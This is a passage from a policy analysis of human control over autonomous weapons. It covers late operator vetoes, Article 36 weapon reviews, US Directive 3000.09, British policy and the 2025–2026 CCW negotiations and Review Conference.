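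Hawley explains that the Pentagon usually fixes a weapon's requirements first and leaves most evaluation until the design is nearly complete. By then there is rarely time or money to change it, so a crew test may show that 30 seconds is too short when it is too late to lengthen it. He recommends having expert operators try prototypes early, because specialists find it easier to correct a design when they can watch people use it.

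### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, which include new ways of using a weapon. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature or banned by a treaty. They can approve a weapon with conditions, such as using it only at sea. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews.

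Article 36 prescribes no procedure and does not require states to publish their findings. Lawyers generally agree that a review must consider a weapon's normal or expected use, but not every possible misuse. This is a good reason to include handoff failure, because an operator whose veto usually comes too late is using the weapon normally. If the developer argues that the weapon is lawful because a person will reject wrong targets, the reviewers need evidence of how often people do so, which tests of the machine alone cannot provide.

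A review has limits even with that evidence. It takes place before anyone knows the circumstances of a particular attack, so commanders still have to judge each use. Its findings can go out of date when the army updates the software, shortens the training or gives each operator more weapons. The state also reviews its own weapon, usually in secret and often after spending heavily on it.

### US Directive 3000.09

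The most detailed published national policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use such weapons, but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

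Hawley's experience suggests that such a phrase may achieve little by itself. Air-defence systems had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. He found that the requirement had little effect on how the systems were designed or used, and that officials considered it almost satisfied if a person was sitting at the controls.

The directive's more specific rules are more useful. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, which the officer in the second Patriot shootdown missed or forgot. They must also give feedback on the system's status, though the directive does not expressly require them to show uncertainty. The armed forces have to test weapons against enemies who adapt, look for unexpected behaviour and test again after changes. For many autonomous weapons, they must also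 demonstrate before fielding that the displays and training allow people to exercise judgement. This requirement could justify testing crew and machine together, but the directive sets no minimum success rate or time to intervene.

It aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The goal is an acceptable level of risk, since a weapon that never fired would avoid such engagements but be useless.

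The directive has no separate rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask the operator for input, so one that has lost contact can only stop. A weapon that loses contact but can stay within those limits does not have to stop under the directive. The current definitions partly replace the 2012 restriction on choosing new targets after losing contact. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, so a weapon designed to search for new targets when it loses contact would count as autonomous and usually need senior approval.

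Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The exemption for supervised defensive systems covers the kind of work that Patriot and Aegis do, so the type of weapon with the best-documented handoff failures does not need this senior approval. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

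Outsiders cannot easily check how well the process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss which weapons had gone through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Congress has since required more disclosure. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes an enacted provision that covers notification of waivers and adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying these weapons.

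The 2023 directive was still in force in July 2026, but the Pentagon was working on an update that President Trump had ordered in June and that was due in early September. Meanwhile, a Senate committee proposed putting much of the policy into law. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets.

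The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be its most valuable provision, because records of near misses would help to show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes, which shootdown investigations cannot do. Realistic testing is needed to find out whether operators can use a right to intervene, but the draft gives much of the responsibility for that testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

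### How British policy compares

The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. As an example of when the second may be needed, the policy describes a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to fire faster than a person can react.

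Britain rejects a category of weapon, while the American directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. The practical difference may be small, because Britain's term "context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American "appropriate". Article 36 also obliges Britain to review new weapons, a treaty duty the United States does not have. Neither policy specifies how much time an operator must have, or how often a veto must work before a commander may rely on it.

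## What have states agreed on human intervention?

States have not agreed on how much time an operator must have to stop a strike. They discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1996 rules on mines. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

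In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In 2023 they asked it to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument", which could be anything from a binding treaty to a political declaration. The group met for 30 days over the next three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

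### The September text

In den Bosch presented the report to the convention's parties the following week, and his summary appears in an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the text requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". This matters for handoffs because indirect control could mean limits that a commander sets hours before a strike.

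The group also agreed for the first time on what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained a few hours before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. A system is autonomous if it can search for a category of targets and choose among them, but not if it can attack only a particular formation that its users have identified. The definition therefore probably covers an air-defence battery with an automatic mode, even if its crew can veto launches.

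The text creates no legal obligations by itself. Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" set no new standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. One state's statement does not settle the meaning for other states, but it does show that not all of the states that agreed to the wording accepted a stricter duty.

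### What the negotiators removed

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, was more specific about how people should keep control. The table compares some of its provisions with what the chair and delegations later said about the text.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the weapon | States should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | The chair's summary does not mention it |
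| Time, area and number of strikes | States should limit all three so that people can anticipate and control the effects | Some measures on control remain, but Panama said important ones were missing |
| Targets | States should restrict use to military objects | The negotiators removed this by July |
| Changes by the weapon itself | The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention | France listed this among the missing elements |
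| Modified weapons | States should review significant modifications | France listed this among the missing elements |
| Unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring them | The chair removed this on 3 September |

The loss of the target restriction matters most to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) interprets the earlier provision as limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted the limit restored because other objects, such as a bus that has carried soldiers, are more likely to have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike.

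In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained why the clause on unlawful weapons had been removed. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. One weakness of the clause was that it would have let states keep some prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

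The restriction on a weapon changing its own mission parameters may have stayed in the text until the last evening. Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, but a week later France said the limits on changing them were absent. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute.

The drafts became weaker in some ways and stronger in others. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers of the talks regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July the draft again required these qualities, along with explainability. In September the chair kept the paragraph but added clarifications, because some states did not accept these as established legal terms.

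The December draft also addressed several human causes of handoff failure. It recommended, but did not require, understandable displays, training, realistic simulations and measures against automation bias. Some observers argued that testing and training should be obligations.

### A veto that comes too late

Suppose again that a defensive system launches 30 seconds after it labels an airliner hostile, and its operator's halt command arrives two seconds later. The September text would probably not settle whether an army may rely on this arrangement. The chair's summary includes no minimum time to intervene. The army could argue that its commander exercised judgement at activation and that indirect control is enough.

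Even the more detailed December draft would not have required timely deactivation. Its "and/or" wording would have let a state choose a self-destruct mechanism instead, even one that would not save the airliner.

A more useful rule in the December and July drafts prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. A commander who knows that the computer mistakes airliners for missiles, and that the veto comes too late, would probably break this rule by activating the system beside a civil air route. But the ban on indiscriminate attacks already leads to the same result. The rule also concerns the weapon's effects, not how long the operator has to veto an attack, so the army could comply by moving the system to an empty stretch of sea without giving the operator more time.

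### Two formulas for human control

Campaigners and the ICRC prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, explain that people mainly used the phrase to mean a necessary minimum of human control and left the details open to encourage agreement. But a 2022 paper with the same main title found no consensus among states on whether the concept added anything.

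Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapon reviews, proposed requiring predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and accountability. It also wanted "timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention". The late veto fails this last condition, even though the operator recognises the airliner before the launch.

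The December draft instead required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to the extent needed to comply with international law, so the amount can vary with the circumstances. A weapon used near a civil air route might need a working human veto to comply, while one used over an empty sea might need no human action after launch.

The difference is clearest with a weapon that may not need a veto. Suppose a drone without a radio link spends two hours searching a closed military area for warships, and its commander has good evidence that no civilian ship is there. Under the context-appropriate formula, the limits on time, area and targets could be enough. Under Article 36's version of meaningful human control, the fact that no one could intervene in time counts against the drone, even if it is very unlikely to hit a civilian ship.

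This makes meaningful human control the more demanding standard for a handoff, but also harder to apply to missile defence. A strict duty to allow timely intervention could rule out ballistic missile defences that save civilians. Supporters could answer that human decisions made before activation also count as control, but that would make the two standards more alike.

Article 36 wanted the stricter standard for a legal reason. If human control does not have to be substantial, armies can define "an attack" ever more broadly, until one human judgement covers so much that it means very little. Human Rights Watch would apply the duty to the use of force rather than to a specific system, so that it covers decisions by people and algorithms throughout the targeting process. In the case of the late veto, the duty would cover the rule that made the operator consult the command post, as well as the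 last 30 seconds.

By September, delegates were describing the adopted text as requiring "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". The new word order may matter because "human" now clearly describes only "judgment", so a state could argue that the weapon's built-in technical limits provide the control. Some campaigners had already noticed the trend. The programme from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists an event during the final session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

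### The Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the delegates approved a draft final document giving the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. They put off deciding whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the group finishes drafting it.

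The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward". Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Both descriptions are fair, since the group may now draft an instrument rather than only list its possible elements. But the mandate is "to elaborate by consensus", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites the Guardian, so any party can still prevent the result from being binding.

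News reports differ on who blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Guardian and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributed the collapse to Russian objections. The Swiss broadcaster that Ziegler quotes named the United States among the opponents, and Jurist named both countries. These accounts can all be true under a consensus rule, because one state's objection is enough to block a mandate and other opponents can let that state take the blame.

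### Why states disagree

Russia argues that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It also expects these weapons to reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. An army could then decide that a veto arriving two seconds late is adequate, as long as it believed its attacks were otherwise lawful.

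The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference. In September it had praised the group's text but said states needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when to review modified ones. It proposed technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This argument has some merit, since a useful rule on late vetoes would need technical details that the drafts lack, such as how to measure an operator's time to intervene. But states could work out those details while negotiating a treaty, as they did with the time limits and failure rates for mines.

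China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not commit to a binding treaty. In a 2022 working paper, it had listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started. A defensive system with a slow veto would probably not meet that description, because its operator could still stop later launches.

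Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Belgium and Austria pushed hardest for a binding treaty and wanted to negotiate it within a year. Austria argued that weapons were developing too quickly for more open-ended discussion, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The dispute over whether an operator must be able to stop an attack supports the second point, because states already interpret the same article differently. A treaty would not settle this dispute by itself. If it required only "control and human judgement", states could still disagree about whether that includes the ability to stop an attack.

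Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint of the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. So they did not all share the seven states' position or deadline. Switzerland, for example, wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. France was willing to negotiate but said it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus.

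The ICRC considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but wanted the treaty to go further. Besides the limit on targets, it wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. None of the three drafts included this ban. The ICRC warned that police could use such weapons outside war, where human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and that criminals and armed groups could acquire them. After the conference, it expressed regret that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

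States that want a treaty sooner could instead use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose negotiations on a new protocol, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). If a majority of the 128 parties agrees (at least 65), the UN convenes a conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

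That is one more than the majority needed, but the 66 did not promise to support an Article 8 conference over the objections of major military powers. South Korea and India, for instance, warned against splitting the work between several forums. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China have not.
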